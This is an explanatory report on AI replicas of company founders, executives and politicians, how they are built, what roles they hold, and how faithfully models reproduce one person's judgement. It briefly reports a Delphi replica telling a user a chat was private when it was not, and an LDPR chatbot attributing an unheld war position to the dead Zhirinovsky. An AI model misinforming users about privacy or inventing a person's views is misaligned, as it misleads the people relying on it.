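# AI replicas of leaders and personal control over institutions

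## What is an AI replica of a leader, and what does it mean to extend control?

Jeremy Allaire is chief executive of Circle, which issues digital tokens tied to the value of ordinary currencies. He trained an AI agent to write and think as he does, using his podcast interviews, his public writing and internal communications. He then opened the agent to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can discuss matters with it before bringing them to him, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026).

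An AI replica is an AI system trained or instructed to answer, advise or decide as one particular person would. That person is the original. The operator is whoever can change, instruct or switch off the replica. The original and the operator are sometimes the same person, as with Allaire, who built his replica himself using Anthropic's model Claude. At the Japanese bank SMBC, a team of staff built the replica of the chief executive.

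Leaders have long extended their influence through deputies, written policies and wills. Unlike a policy or a will, a replica can answer questions the leader never heard. It can also answer many people at once, and continue after the leader has retired or died. This might extend the leader's control over an institution or give that control to somebody else.

### Deepfakes, AI executives and assistants

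A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or voice of a real person, and a human still has to supply the words. One example is the cloned voice of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman in Masters of Scale's *Meet “Reid-ish”*. Hoffman's video double, Reid AI, is a replica because it produces answers that Hoffman never gave. Those answers come from a chatbot built on 20 years of his books, speeches and podcasts.

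An AI executive does not have to imitate a particular person. Developers who had lost their jobs to an "AI transformation" built an AI that can replace a chief executive, as TechRadar reported in *It allows workers to experiment with the same logic*. Such software might well change who holds power in a company, but it would not keep carrying out any particular leader's wishes.

Assistants are harder to separate from replicas. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that adapt to a user's preferences from agents that reproduce the user's voice, reasoning and identity. The "personal AI agent" that Uzzi (2026) criticises in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI* is an assistant, unlike Meta's replica of Zuckerberg. An assistant needs an instruction from its user, while a replica supplies an answer where its original has given none, which is why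 it could matter when a leader is overloaded, ill or dead. The same software can change from one to the other. Allaire's agent began as an assistant that helped him with drafts, and it became a stand-in for him once he let employees consult it.

Whether a system is a replica depends on how it is used, not on what a company calls it. In 2024 Panasonic and a partner institute built an AI from the writings, speeches and voice recordings of Panasonic's founder, Konosuke Matsushita. Duan (2024), in *Japan's 'God of Management' Comes Back to Life as AI Model*, called it a clone and said one of its aims was to help make business decisions. In a footnote to *Outside Director/UTokyo Professor × Group CTO* (2026), Panasonic describes the same system as a way to convey Matsushita's philosophy and denies any intention to replicate or represent him. A manager who asks the system what Matsushita wrote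 about suppliers is using it as a searchable archive, but one who asks what he would do about a supplier today, and gets an answer, is using it as a replica.

### How builders make a replica

Every replica of this kind starts from a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. The model provides fluent language, general knowledge and some ability to reason. When no material from the leader bears on a question, the answer comes from the model's general training, in the leader's style.

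Builders then write instructions that describe the person, usually in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before every conversation. Instructions set tone, role and limits, and they are easy to change, but they don't always work as intended. *Inside SMBC's AI CEO and Beyond*, an SMBC Group interview with the people who built a replica of chief executive Toru Nakashima on one of OpenAI's GPT models, describes their attempts to reproduce his humour. When they told the model to be witty, it began every reply with "In terms of wit". Telling it to talk like a comedian also failed, and "be cynical" came closest to how Nakashima jokes.

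Instructions can also include evidence about the person. Wellyanto and colleagues note that some researchers paste in two hours of interview transcripts. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) combined real chief executives' communications with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the basic concerns behind moral judgements, to simulate how individual leaders make decisions.

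A long career won't fit in a prompt, so many builders add retrieval. They store the person's documents in a searchable collection; when a question arrives, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and hands them to the model together with the question. Retrieval adds facts and recorded opinions, and the builders can update the collection without retraining anything. SMBC's replica has five such collections:

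- Nakashima's past statements, internal and external
- the views of about 20 executives on his character and style
- the history of the bank and its group
- his remarks at management meetings
- material on his wit

The statements go back to December 2023 and the bank introduced the tool in July 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Expansion of 'AI CEO' and 'AI Boss' in Japan*.

Builders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the person's own words. This adjusts the model's numerical weights so that the person's habits of speech become its default. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods using about 72,000 private messages that one volunteer had written over roughly ten years. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked candidate replies, including the volunteer's real one, by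 how likely each was to be genuine. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where style matters, while retrieval and a related memory system helped more with opinions and preferences. Fine-tuning combined with retrieval did best, outranking retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61%.

In one of Guo and colleagues' illustrations, three models were asked what films the volunteer likes. The fine-tuned model named mysteries and science fiction, the model with retrieval named action and fantasy, and the model with both named science fiction. Guo and colleagues offer this as a contrast between style and grounded detail, but the answers also differ about the volunteer's taste, so the choice of method altered the opinion as well as the phrasing. A builder who makes the same choice for a chief executive's replica could alter the advice that staff receive, perhaps without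 noticing.

The study covers one volunteer and a small model, so its ranking of methods is provisional. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that fine-tuned models with a memory system fooled people in 44% of interactions, compared with 25% for prompting. But *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), which tested the substance of people's answers in two sets of survey data, found that fine-tuned models recovered less of what was peculiar to each respondent than the untuned models did.

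A replica doesn't need a synthetic voice or face. In *Reid Hoffman meets his AI twin*, Hoffman (2024) lists separate suppliers for his double's video, voice and answers, with a custom chatbot producing the answers. The voice and face don't improve the replica's judgement, but they can lead people to trust an answer as they would trust someone they recognise, whether the answer is good or bad.

### From messenger to decision-maker

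A replica's importance to an institution depends largely on what people let it do. Most of the possibilities fall into four roles, ordered here from least to most powerful.

- A messenger delivers words that a person has already settled. The chief marketing officer of Wasabi, a cloud storage company, "presented" at a board meeting through a video of his avatar because he could not attend. A likeness is enough for this job, and any capacity to imitate judgement goes unused.
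- An adviser gives an opinion that a human being can take or leave. SMBC's sales staff test proposals on the AI Nakashima, and employees upload slides to get its rather blunt feedback.
- A delegate within limits acts alone inside a boundary that somebody has drawn, such as spending below a fixed sum. Wellyanto and colleagues imagine a virtual chief of staff that answers a person's emails as that person would, with the recipients none the wiser.
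- A decision-maker settles the matter, and no human being has to confirm the result. The Star's *Could AI keep people ‘alive’ after death?* described researchers and entrepreneurs who were already pondering digital versions of the dead that "may steer companies".

A replica may not fit a single role. Sam Liang, chief executive of the transcription company Otter, wants an avatar to attend meetings in his place. Axios reported in *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) that the prototype is eventually meant to answer questions and join the discussion. The avatar would start as an adviser, but if colleagues took its answers as Liang's final word, it would in practice be deciding for him as a delegate, even though nobody had chosen to give it that role.

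### Formal authority, real authority, reach and duration

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A chief executive who may approve or reject every project has formal authority over them. But if the chief executive is too busy to study the projects and signs whatever a division manager proposes, the manager has real authority.

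Their model makes the point with a few quantities. A superior learns which project is best with probability E, and a subordinate does so with probability e. If the superior knows, she picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, she approves his proposal, which is worth αB to her on average; α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his preferences serve hers. If neither knows, nothing goes ahead. Her expected payoff is

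EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose she manages to look properly into one proposal in five (E = 0.2), while her subordinates know their business four times in five (e = 0.8). She has the formal authority over everything, and they settle 64% of it.

Aghion and Tirole's formula predates AI replicas of chief executives, but a replica would affect α. If subordinates consult a faithful replica before they write their proposals, the proposals should come closer to what the superior would have chosen, which would raise α. With the figures above, a rise in α from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts her payoff, before costs, from 0.52B to about 0.78B, although she examines no more proposals than before. If somebody has skewed the replica, α could fall instead, and she would be no better able to notice.

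In that example, the subordinates still settle as many proposals as before, but the leader's reach has grown. Reach is the number of decisions in an institution that follow one person's wishes at a given time. Circle shows how this might happen. If an employee revises a plan after talking to Allaire's replica and then never needs to raise it with Allaire, the decision follows Allaire's wishes without using any of his time. The size of the audience is a poor measure of reach, because a thousand employees may chat with a replica without changing any of their decisions.

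Duration is how long decisions keep following a person's wishes, including after incapacity or death. Matsushita died in 1989. Panasonic said it built the AI because fewer and fewer people remained whom he had trained directly, The Japan Times (2024) reported. If a manager there settles a question today as Matsushita would have wished, Matsushita's influence has lasted more than 35 years after his death. His books alone could achieve some of that. The replica adds duration only where it settles questions his books don't answer, and there it is hardest to check because nobody can ask him. The issue also arises in ordinary jobs. Staff at a video-game media company in Shandong, China, dealt with the AI avatar of a former employee, according to People's Daily's *Clones de IA generan debate sobre ética en el trabajo* (2026).

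### Who has the right to decide in a company and in a trust

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board, usually with one vote per share. The board appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders decide few other things directly; Aghion and Tirole mention mergers and changes to the charter. A leader's formal position therefore depends on keeping the board's confidence or holding enough votes to choose the board. Someone with a majority of the votes can usually choose the board for as long as they keep their shares.

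In a trust, a settlor gives property to a trustee and sets terms for how the trustee must manage it and for whose benefit, or for what purpose. The trustee holds legal title but has to follow those terms. A settlor who wants a continuing say generally has to reserve one in the terms. The property can include company shares, so a founder may die and leave a controlling block of votes with a trustee, who casts them under instructions the founder wrote years earlier. Founders seldom foresee every decision a trustee will face, and a replica of the founder is one conceivable way to guide the decisions that the instructions don't cover.

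### Two rival hypotheses

According to the extension hypothesis, a replica increases a leader's control because people can consult the leader's judgement through it when the leader is absent. As a result, more decisions follow the leader's wishes, or decisions follow them for longer.

Under the operator hypothesis, control passes to whoever runs the replica. Staff believe they are following the leader, but they are following the person who chose the documents and wrote the instructions. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab describes the danger as "identity itself becoming programmable" in an interview with Kwek for *Some of tech's CEO suite is cloning itself with AI*.

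SMBC's account of its own tool gives the operator hypothesis some support, with no hint of bad faith. Tomoya Hasebe, the executive officer behind the project, decides what to extract from transcripts of management meetings and what Nakashima meant by it, "filtering it through my own interpretation". He also added his own notes and memories from 20 years of knowing Nakashima. He consulted the other executives to reduce his personal bias, but an employee who asks the AI Nakashima for guidance still gets Nakashima largely as Hasebe understands him. Nakashima uses the tool himself, which gives him some chance to spot errors.

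A small incident at Delphi, a company that sells replicas, fits the extension hypothesis better. An Axios reporter asked the replica of Delphi's chief executive, Dara Ladjevardian, whether he could see their conversation, and it replied that the chat was private. Ladjevardian said that he could read the chats and that the reply was probably a bug. A leader with such access can learn what employees ask and worry about, which an overloaded superior normally doesn't know.

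Both hypotheses can hold for one replica at different times. While Allaire runs his own replica, its operator's wishes are his own, so the hypotheses predict much the same behaviour. They predict different behaviour when the operator wants something the leader would have refused. A living leader may find out and object, but after the leader's death someone else has to be the operator.

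## Which leaders have been replicated, and what were the replicas allowed to do?

Most leaders known to have replicas run companies and are still alive, so they can object if a replica misrepresents them. A few are dead, and their successors decide what the replica is for. In nearly every known case, the replica is used to deliver messages or give advice.

### Living executives

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has the most ambitious project. In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company was building a photorealistic, animated Mark Zuckerberg to talk with employees in his place (the article also ran in The Irish Times as *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff*). The training material includes Zuckerberg's mannerisms, tone and public statements, along with his recent thinking about company strategy. That recent thinking is the part most likely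 to change what employees do, because it is harder for them to find than his public statements.

The character could offer employees conversation and feedback, which would make it an adviser. All of this comes from unnamed people. Three of them said that Meta had begun to prioritise the character, and only one described Zuckerberg's personal part in training and testing it. The project was at an early stage, and Meta was struggling to make such characters look real without a lag in the conversation. The character was meant to make employees feel more connected to the founder. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) puts the number of employees at 79,000, so few can expect much of his time.

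Meta's "CEO agent" is a separate project, an assistant for Zuckerberg. By September 2026 he was using it to get answers that had previously reached him through several layers of staff, according to Uzzi, who drew on a Reuters investigation. It is unclear whether employees have ever used the replica, which would convey his views to them.

For now, Zuckerberg still needs employees to carry out his decisions. His control would grow far more if AI agents that follow his wishes replaced them. Meta considered something close to this in Project OT, in which agents would have taken over much of the work of thousands of people. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) reported from internal documents that employees rebelled and the technology disappointed. Meta dropped its most aggressive cuts after internal data raised doubts about whether a large increase in AI-assisted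 coding was bringing a matching improvement in its products.

The evidence about Circle is firmer because Jeremy Allaire described his replica on the record. He calls it the "Jeremy Allaire skill". The Straits Times mentions no power to approve spending, hire anyone or commit Circle to anything, so the replica is an adviser, like SMBC's replica of Toru Nakashima.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in an early 2026 podcast interview that his employees had built an AI clone of him, The Next Web reported. Staff also built Nakashima's replica.

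Other executives have made replicas that talk mainly to outsiders. Reid Hoffman's Reid AI advises the public, not a staff that takes his direction. Eric Yuan, chief executive of the video-call company Zoom, and Keith Rabois, a managing director at the investment firm Khosla Ventures, also have replicas. Axios reported that executives put their replicas on investor calls and have them talk with new employees about company culture. New employees have had little chance to learn the leader's views in other ways, so a replica could influence them more than it would influence a long-serving manager. Axios named no company that uses a replica with new employees.

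The Swedish payments company Klarna used an AI avatar of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, to present its quarterly results in a video in May 2025. The avatar only delivered figures and a message that the company had settled beforehand. Klarna later opened a telephone line on which customers could give feedback to an AI version of him. The line lets him appear to listen to thousands of customers without giving them any say in what he does.

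Several leaders with replicas, including Dara Ladjevardian of Delphi, also sell AI products. One of the Financial Times' sources said that influencers and creators might get characters of their own if the Zuckerberg character succeeds. A chief executive's replica can therefore also serve as a product demonstration, which gives the company a reason to publicise it and perhaps to exaggerate its usefulness.

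### Dead founders

Panasonic's AI version of Konosuke Matsushita is the best-documented replica of a dead founder. Panasonic said in a November 2024 press release that its purpose was to explore his philosophy and pass it on, according to Fortune's *Japan’s ‘god of management’ has come back as an AI avatar* (2024). In a demonstration, the AI was asked whether living a good life meant living long, and it recommended the spirit of youth, liveliness and hope. Panasonic also aimed to have it help with business decisions after further development, Duan reported at the time.

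The system's developers at Panasonic and the Matsuo Institute explained how they built it in a Japanese conference paper by 大西, 高岸 and colleagues (2025), *「松下幸之助」再現AIシステムの開発*. They wanted it to respond to present-day problems, because books and lectures made it hard for employees to apply Matsushita's ideas in their daily work. Their first version gave short, abstract answers, so they reworked it:

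- They put Matsushita's old-fashioned phrasing into standard Japanese and removed sayings that repeated one another.
- They wrote a question to go with each saying, so that the software could match a user's question to it.
- They had the software retrieve ten passages for each answer, up from five.
- They rewrote the prompt to supply historical background and to favour sayings tied to certain ideas, such as "respect for people".

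Eight people from Panasonic's corporate history office and the PHP Institute, a research and publishing house that Matsushita founded, scored the results from 1 to 5 and gave feedback over three rounds. They included scholars of Matsushita and people he had trained. The average score rose from 2.70 to 3.90 for historical accuracy and from 3.06 to 4.45 for sounding like Matsushita. Nobody scored whether he would have made the decisions the replica recommended.

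The revision also changed what the replica recommended. When the developers asked what matters most in management, the first version answered enthusiasm, while the revised version answered respect for people, followed by a sound management philosophy. 大西 and colleagues present this as an improvement, and the scholars praised the new version as faithful. Matsushita may well have held both views, but a manager choosing between a driven candidate and a considerate one might promote a different person depending on which version she consulted. Matsushita could not object when the developers and their eight reviewers decided which of his ideas should come first.

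There is little sign that the replica has since been used in business decisions. Neither the developers' paper nor Panasonic's May 2026 account gives an example of a decision it influenced. In the Panasonic account, Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who has worked with the company on AI, expected humans to keep making the final judgement. Matsuo has a formal role in governing Panasonic as an outside director since June 2025, while the AI Matsushita has none.

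The Chinese AI company SenseTime also replicated its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, who died in December 2023. A few months later, a digital likeness of Tang gave a humorous talk at the company's annual party. Its role was ceremonial, and employees did not have to act on anything it said.

### Politicians

Vladimir Zhirinovsky led Russia's far-right Liberal Democratic Party, the LDPR, until he died in April 2022. A year later the party announced plans for an AI model of him and said its task would be exclusively educational, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians plan to create neural network based on dead right-wing politician* (2023). The LDPR unveiled the chatbot in June 2023 at an economic forum in St Petersburg. The party said it was trained on more than 18,000 hours of speeches and interviews, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Far-Right Party Unveils AI Chatbot of Deceased Leader*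 (2023).

At the forum, the chatbot went beyond education and forecast that Russia's victory in Ukraine was inevitable and that the war would go on until the Russian people were safe. Zhirinovsky had entered hospital in early February 2022, and doctors put him into a coma a few days later, before the invasion began. He had predicted the invasion to within two days, and given his nationalism, he would likely have supported it. But he never saw how the war went and left no opinion on when it should end, so the chatbot attributed one to him that agreed with the Kremlin's.

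Ilya Gambashidze, a political strategist whom the Kremlin's domestic policy team had found for Zhirinovsky's party, came up with the idea for the chatbot, according to *A Russian Nostradamus to rival The Simpsons* (2025) by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. Meduza calls the model primitive and says it answers basic questions in Zhirinovsky's manner, so it is at most an adviser.

The Kremlin chose Leonid Slutsky, an outsider to Zhirinovsky's inner circle, to lead the LDPR. A party congress elected him in May 2022, more than a year before the chatbot launched, so the chatbot did not decide who would run the party. Slutsky later removed his main opponents from the party's supreme council. A source close to the leadership told Meduza that Slutsky now effectively controls the party's machinery and core finances.

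Zhirinovsky's image did help the party under its new leadership, mostly through older techniques. The LDPR used his photographs, viral videos, supposed prophecies, cardboard cutouts and the slogan "Zhirinovsky's mission lives on". The Kremlin had told one official to lift the party into second place in a regional parliament, and the official described flooding social media with this material to bring out voters. Slutsky still finished last in the 2024 presidential election. In polls by VTsIOM, a Kremlin-linked institute, the share of Russians who trusted Zhirinovsky rose from 60% in the month he died to 66% three years later.

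The LDPR's experience supports part of the operator hypothesis, because the people who controlled Zhirinovsky's image after his death used it for their own purposes. Under Slutsky, the party campaigned as the party of Zhirinovsky while giving up what remained of its autonomy in exchange for the Kremlin's backing. But old videos and posters were enough to do this, and the chatbot seems to have added little. Zhirinovsky's own lasting influence came from how he had built the party. An insider told Meduza that Slutsky kept his post because nobody inside the party could replace him, and that Zhirinovsky had arranged this deliberately.

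In April 2026 a committee of the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, backed a ban on using dead people's voices and images in campaign material, including AI versions. The LDPR would have to stop campaigning with its digital Zhirinovsky, according to www1.ru's *Neuro-Zhirinovsky will not be allowed to campaign in elections* (2026). The committee exempted candidates, as Калинина reported in *Комитет Думы одобрил запрет на ИИ-образы людей в предвыборной агитации*, so a living politician could apparently still campaign with an AI version of himself.

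President Putin signed a law on the use of images in campaigning on 2 May, according to www1.ru's *Presidential Administration Names AI as Key Challenge During State Duma Elections* (2026). That August an election commission in Siberia ruled against 20,000 Communist campaign newspapers that carried a photograph of a monument to Lenin, the Russian weekly Аргументы Недели reported in *Коммунистам запретили гордиться мертвым вождем* (2026). Officials who object to a photograph of a statue would be unlikely to allow a talking AI replica of Zhirinovsky in a campaign. The ban applies to campaign material, so party officials could still consult a replica in private.

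In December 2023, while former Pakistani prime minister Imran Khan was in prison, his party played a speech in his cloned voice at an online rally. The party had written the script by expanding notes that Khan sent out through his lawyers. It used the cloned voice again for a victory speech after the February 2024 election. The clone delivered Khan's messages, although whoever expanded his notes had some influence over what it said. It let him keep addressing voters after the state had tried to silence him. His party's candidates won more seats than any other group, but his rivals formed the government.

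Serving politicians have been more cautious. In August 2025 the British MP Mark Sewards introduced an AI version of himself that answers constituents' questions, which may save his staff some time. The replica cannot vote for him in the House of Commons, where he is one of 650 members.

### Leaders and audiences who refused

In an interview published in September 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had refused a request to authorise an artificial version of himself that would have given anyone a personal audience online. A pope's authority over believers depends heavily on their trust that his words are his own, so he had more to lose than a chief executive whose replica makes a poor sales pitch.

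Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that he found replicas fascinating but probably wouldn't make one of himself. Box is instead building agents that draw on a whole company's knowledge. Such an agent might answer many of the questions employees would otherwise ask a replica, without treating one person's opinion as the answer. Julie Carpenter, a social scientist who studies AI, warned in the same article that a leader's replica could lead employees or the public to think that nobody at the top is accountable.

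Some people refuse to talk to a leader's replica, which then can't extend the leader's control over them. Lou Shipley, a former technology chief executive, teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School and offered them meetings with his AI double. "They actually want to meet me," he told The Straits Times. Adam Dorrell, chief executive of the software company CustomerGauge, had a similar experience with a double trained on about two million words of his material.

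### Many advisers and no decision-makers

The table gives the most powerful role that each replica is known to have had, or was meant to have.

| Original | Public since | Audience | Role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | April 2026 | Employees, if Meta releases it | Adviser (planned) | Unnamed insiders |
| Jeremy Allaire, Circle | June 2026 | More than 1,000 employees | Adviser | Allaire on the record |
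| Toru Nakashima, SMBC | July 2025 | Employees | Adviser | The bank's own account |
| Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber | Early 2026 | Not stated | Unclear | Khosrowshahi in a podcast |
| Reid Hoffman | 2024 | The public | Adviser | Hoffman's own account |
| Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna | May 2025 | Investors, later customers | Messenger | Company video |
| Wasabi's marketing chief | June 2026 | The board | Messenger | A named colleague |
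| Konosuke Matsushita, Panasonic | November 2024 | Managers and employees | Adviser | Announcement and developers' paper |
| Tang Xiao'ou, SenseTime | Early 2024 | Employees | Messenger | Company event |
| Vladimir Zhirinovsky, LDPR | June 2023 | The public | Adviser | Party launch and press reports |
| Imran Khan | December 2023 | Voters | Messenger | Party broadcast |
| Mark Sewards, MP | August 2025 | Constituents | Adviser | His own launch |

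Seven of these twelve replicas give advice or were meant to, four deliver messages, and the role of Khosrowshahi's replica is unclear. None is known to act as a delegate or to make decisions. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has given an AI system a seat on its board, but that system isn't a replica of anyone. Only four of the seven advisers serve people inside the institution that the person they copy runs or founded: the replicas of Allaire, Nakashima, Matsushita and, if Meta releases it, Zuckerberg. The other three talk to the public, who don't take orders from the person being copied.

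Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast about product management, has come closest to delegating to a replica, though he has no large institution to run. When people want his advice or want to pitch to him, he sends some of them to his double, Lennybot. It has about 100 conversations a day, according to The Straits Times. If someone with a pitch gives up after talking to Lennybot, Rachitsky never hears the pitch. A chief executive's replica could come to filter proposals in the same way, even if its official role were only to advise.

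None of these replicas is documented as having changed who holds power. When the replicas appeared, Allaire and Nakashima already ran their companies and Slutsky led the LDPR. The public record would probably show if a replica had taken over a leader's office or votes, but it is much less likely to show an employee at Circle or SMBC quietly dropping a proposal because the replica criticised it. To find out how often that happens, the companies would have to count the proposals that staff change or abandon after consulting the replica, and check how many of them the leader would have approved.

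## How closely can a model reproduce one person's judgement?

Fidelity is how often a replica gives the answer or decision that its original would give. To measure it, researchers put the same questions to both and count the matches. They also check how often people match themselves, because someone who rates a policy 4 out of 5 today may rate it 3 a fortnight later, and it would be unfair to mark a replica down for missing an answer that the person wouldn't repeat. The usual measure is therefore a ratio, often called normalised accuracy:

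normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the replica matches ÷ share of their own answers that the person repeats

If a replica matches 68% of someone's answers, and that person repeats 80% of them when asked the same questions again, the ratio is 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replica predicts the answers as accurately as the person repeats them. The replica in this example still got 32 out of 100 answers wrong, so the ratio of 0.85 is not the share it got right.

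Lucky guesses also raise the ratio. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions matches half of anyone's answers, for a ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.63. Subtracting the guessing rate from both parts of the ratio gives a stricter score. With two options per question, the replica above scores (0.68 − 0.50) ÷ (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.60. With four options it scores 0.78, because random guessing would match only a quarter of the answers.

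### Imitating a leader's voice

Some studies measure only whether people can tell a replica's words from the original's. *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) describes one such experiment with a chief executive's employees. The researchers trained an AI on the chief executive's past communications and asked employees which answers were really the executive's. Employees correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time, somewhat better than chance.

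Employees also rated an answer as less helpful when they believed an AI had written it, even when the chief executive had written it. A second study, with a general audience and the public statements of several chief executives, also found lower ratings for answers labelled as AI. A leader who is open about using a replica may therefore lose some influence over staff, which gives leaders a reason to be less open.

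An older experiment came closer to testing judgement. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model. For each question, they asked experts on his work to pick his answer from five, four of which came from the model. The experts were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected.

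Experts who picked the wrong answer must have found the model's position plausible for Dennett, so the test measured more than phrasing. But several incompatible answers can all sound like Dennett, and he would have given at most one of them. An employee who can't tell a replica from the chief executive still can't be sure that the chief executive would give the same advice.

### Predicting survey answers

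Most fidelity research tests whether a model can predict a person's survey answers. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They pasted each transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate the person. Then they asked the people and their replicas 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The people answered again two weeks later.

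The replicas matched 68.85% of the answers and the people repeated 81.25% of their own, which gives a ratio of 0.85. Guessing would have matched about 27%, and subtracting that from both percentages lowers the ratio to 0.77. Without this correction, replicas that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached a ratio of 0.71. Deleting 80% of each interview at random lowered the uncorrected ratio only from 0.85 to 0.79.

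Park and colleagues also built replicas of a sample of 100 people from their answers to other surveys and games instead of interviews, and these reached only 0.76. The interviews helped less in games played for money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger, where replicas built from interviews did not have a significantly smaller average error than replicas given only demographic facts.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University built a public dataset for the same purpose, *Twin-2K-500*, by surveying 2,058 Americans for almost two and a half hours each. They gave a model most of each person's answers and had it predict the rest, which came from classic experiments on biases and from a study of prices. The model's accuracy was 71.72%, against 81.72% for people answering the same questions again, a ratio of 0.88. This is higher than the 0.85 from Park and colleagues, but the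 Columbia measure gives partial credit for near misses, and random guessing scored 59.17%. Subtracting the guessing score from both accuracies lowers the ratio to 0.56.

The replicas in the Columbia study tended to choose more cautiously than the people they copied. Asked about a hypothetical flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it, about 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their replicas. In a choice between two lotteries, every replica took the safer one, while the people were split. If replicas of leaders err in the same direction, a founder who made a fortune through rash bets could have a replica that avoids them.

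For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to applying for jobs. They also tested models given less information about each person, or none.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
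| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy measures how close the replica's answers came to the person's on each scale. A model given no information about the individuals scored 0.734, so nearly all of the replica's apparent fidelity came from general patterns in how people answer. The correlation measures whether the model can tell people apart, for instance by predicting higher scores for those who give them. The 500 answers improved the correlation more than the accuracy, but at 0.197 it is still weak.

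Peng and colleagues criticise the earlier work by Park and colleagues because its data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Their own results are also limited, because they used one method, which relied on survey answers, and models that are no longer the best. But *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether the personal information in such replicas is strong and stable enough for them to replace human answers.

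To check whether its replica is faithful, a company should therefore compare it with an ordinary chatbot. Suppose SMBC's AI Nakashima approves a branch manager's proposal, and a GPT model that hasn't been told to imitate him approves it for the same reasons. The manager believes she is following Nakashima, but she would have received the same advice without the replica.

### Predicting what executives expect

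The best evidence about executives comes from *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026). The study used 6,075 answers that chief financial officers of public companies gave to a confidential survey between 2002 and 2025. For each answer, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to play that person on that date and rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The model could search the web but was told to ignore anything published after that date. If the person had answered before, the model also received up to 12 of their previous scores.

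Those previous scores mattered more than any other information. Without them, the model gave executives similar ratings, and its scores varied only 26% as much as the real ones, compared with 90% when the previous scores were included. The model wasn't just repeating the last score, because its forecasts still helped to predict the new answer after the researchers accounted for the old one.

The fit was about as good for executives' optimism about their own companies, but weaker for their revenue growth forecasts. One likely reason is that finance chiefs draw on orders and contracts that outsiders can't see. Graham and colleagues don't claim the model reasons as the executives do. They tested what executives expect, but two executives who are equally gloomy about the economy may respond differently. One may cut staff while the other buys a weakened rival.

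### Predicting consequential decisions

Unlike a survey answer, a leader's decision may cause people to lose jobs or money. Judges are the most convenient people to study for decisions with real consequences, because they make many comparable ones and publish them.

Individual judges have habits that software can detect. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained separate models on the past decisions of individual French appeal judges, using 18,937 rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Each model captured stable patterns that did not carry over to other judges. This is encouraging for building replicas of decision-makers, although few executives decide the same kind of question hundreds of times.

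Older software, which did not use language models, predicted 73% of the individual votes of US Supreme Court justices between 1998 and 2015, according to *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023). The court reverses the lower court in about 60% of cases, so always predicting a win for the side that appealed would get about 60% of case outcomes right. The software also had the oral argument in each case. A replica that stands in for an absent chief executive has no comparable evidence, because the chief executive hasn't looked at the proposal.

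A model can decide cases competently and still be a poor copy of a particular judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. A law professor might prefer the model's decisions, but it failed as a stand-in for those judges. It was given no information about any particular judge, so the experiment shows the defaults that a replica may fall back on when it has little material about the person.

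*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) used AI agents to represent the members of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a later system in which agents debate the options and vote, predicted the outcome of 93.75% of meetings in 2023 and 2024, or 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. But Federal Reserve officials usually signal the committee's decision in advance, and a system can predict that decision correctly while misjudging several members.

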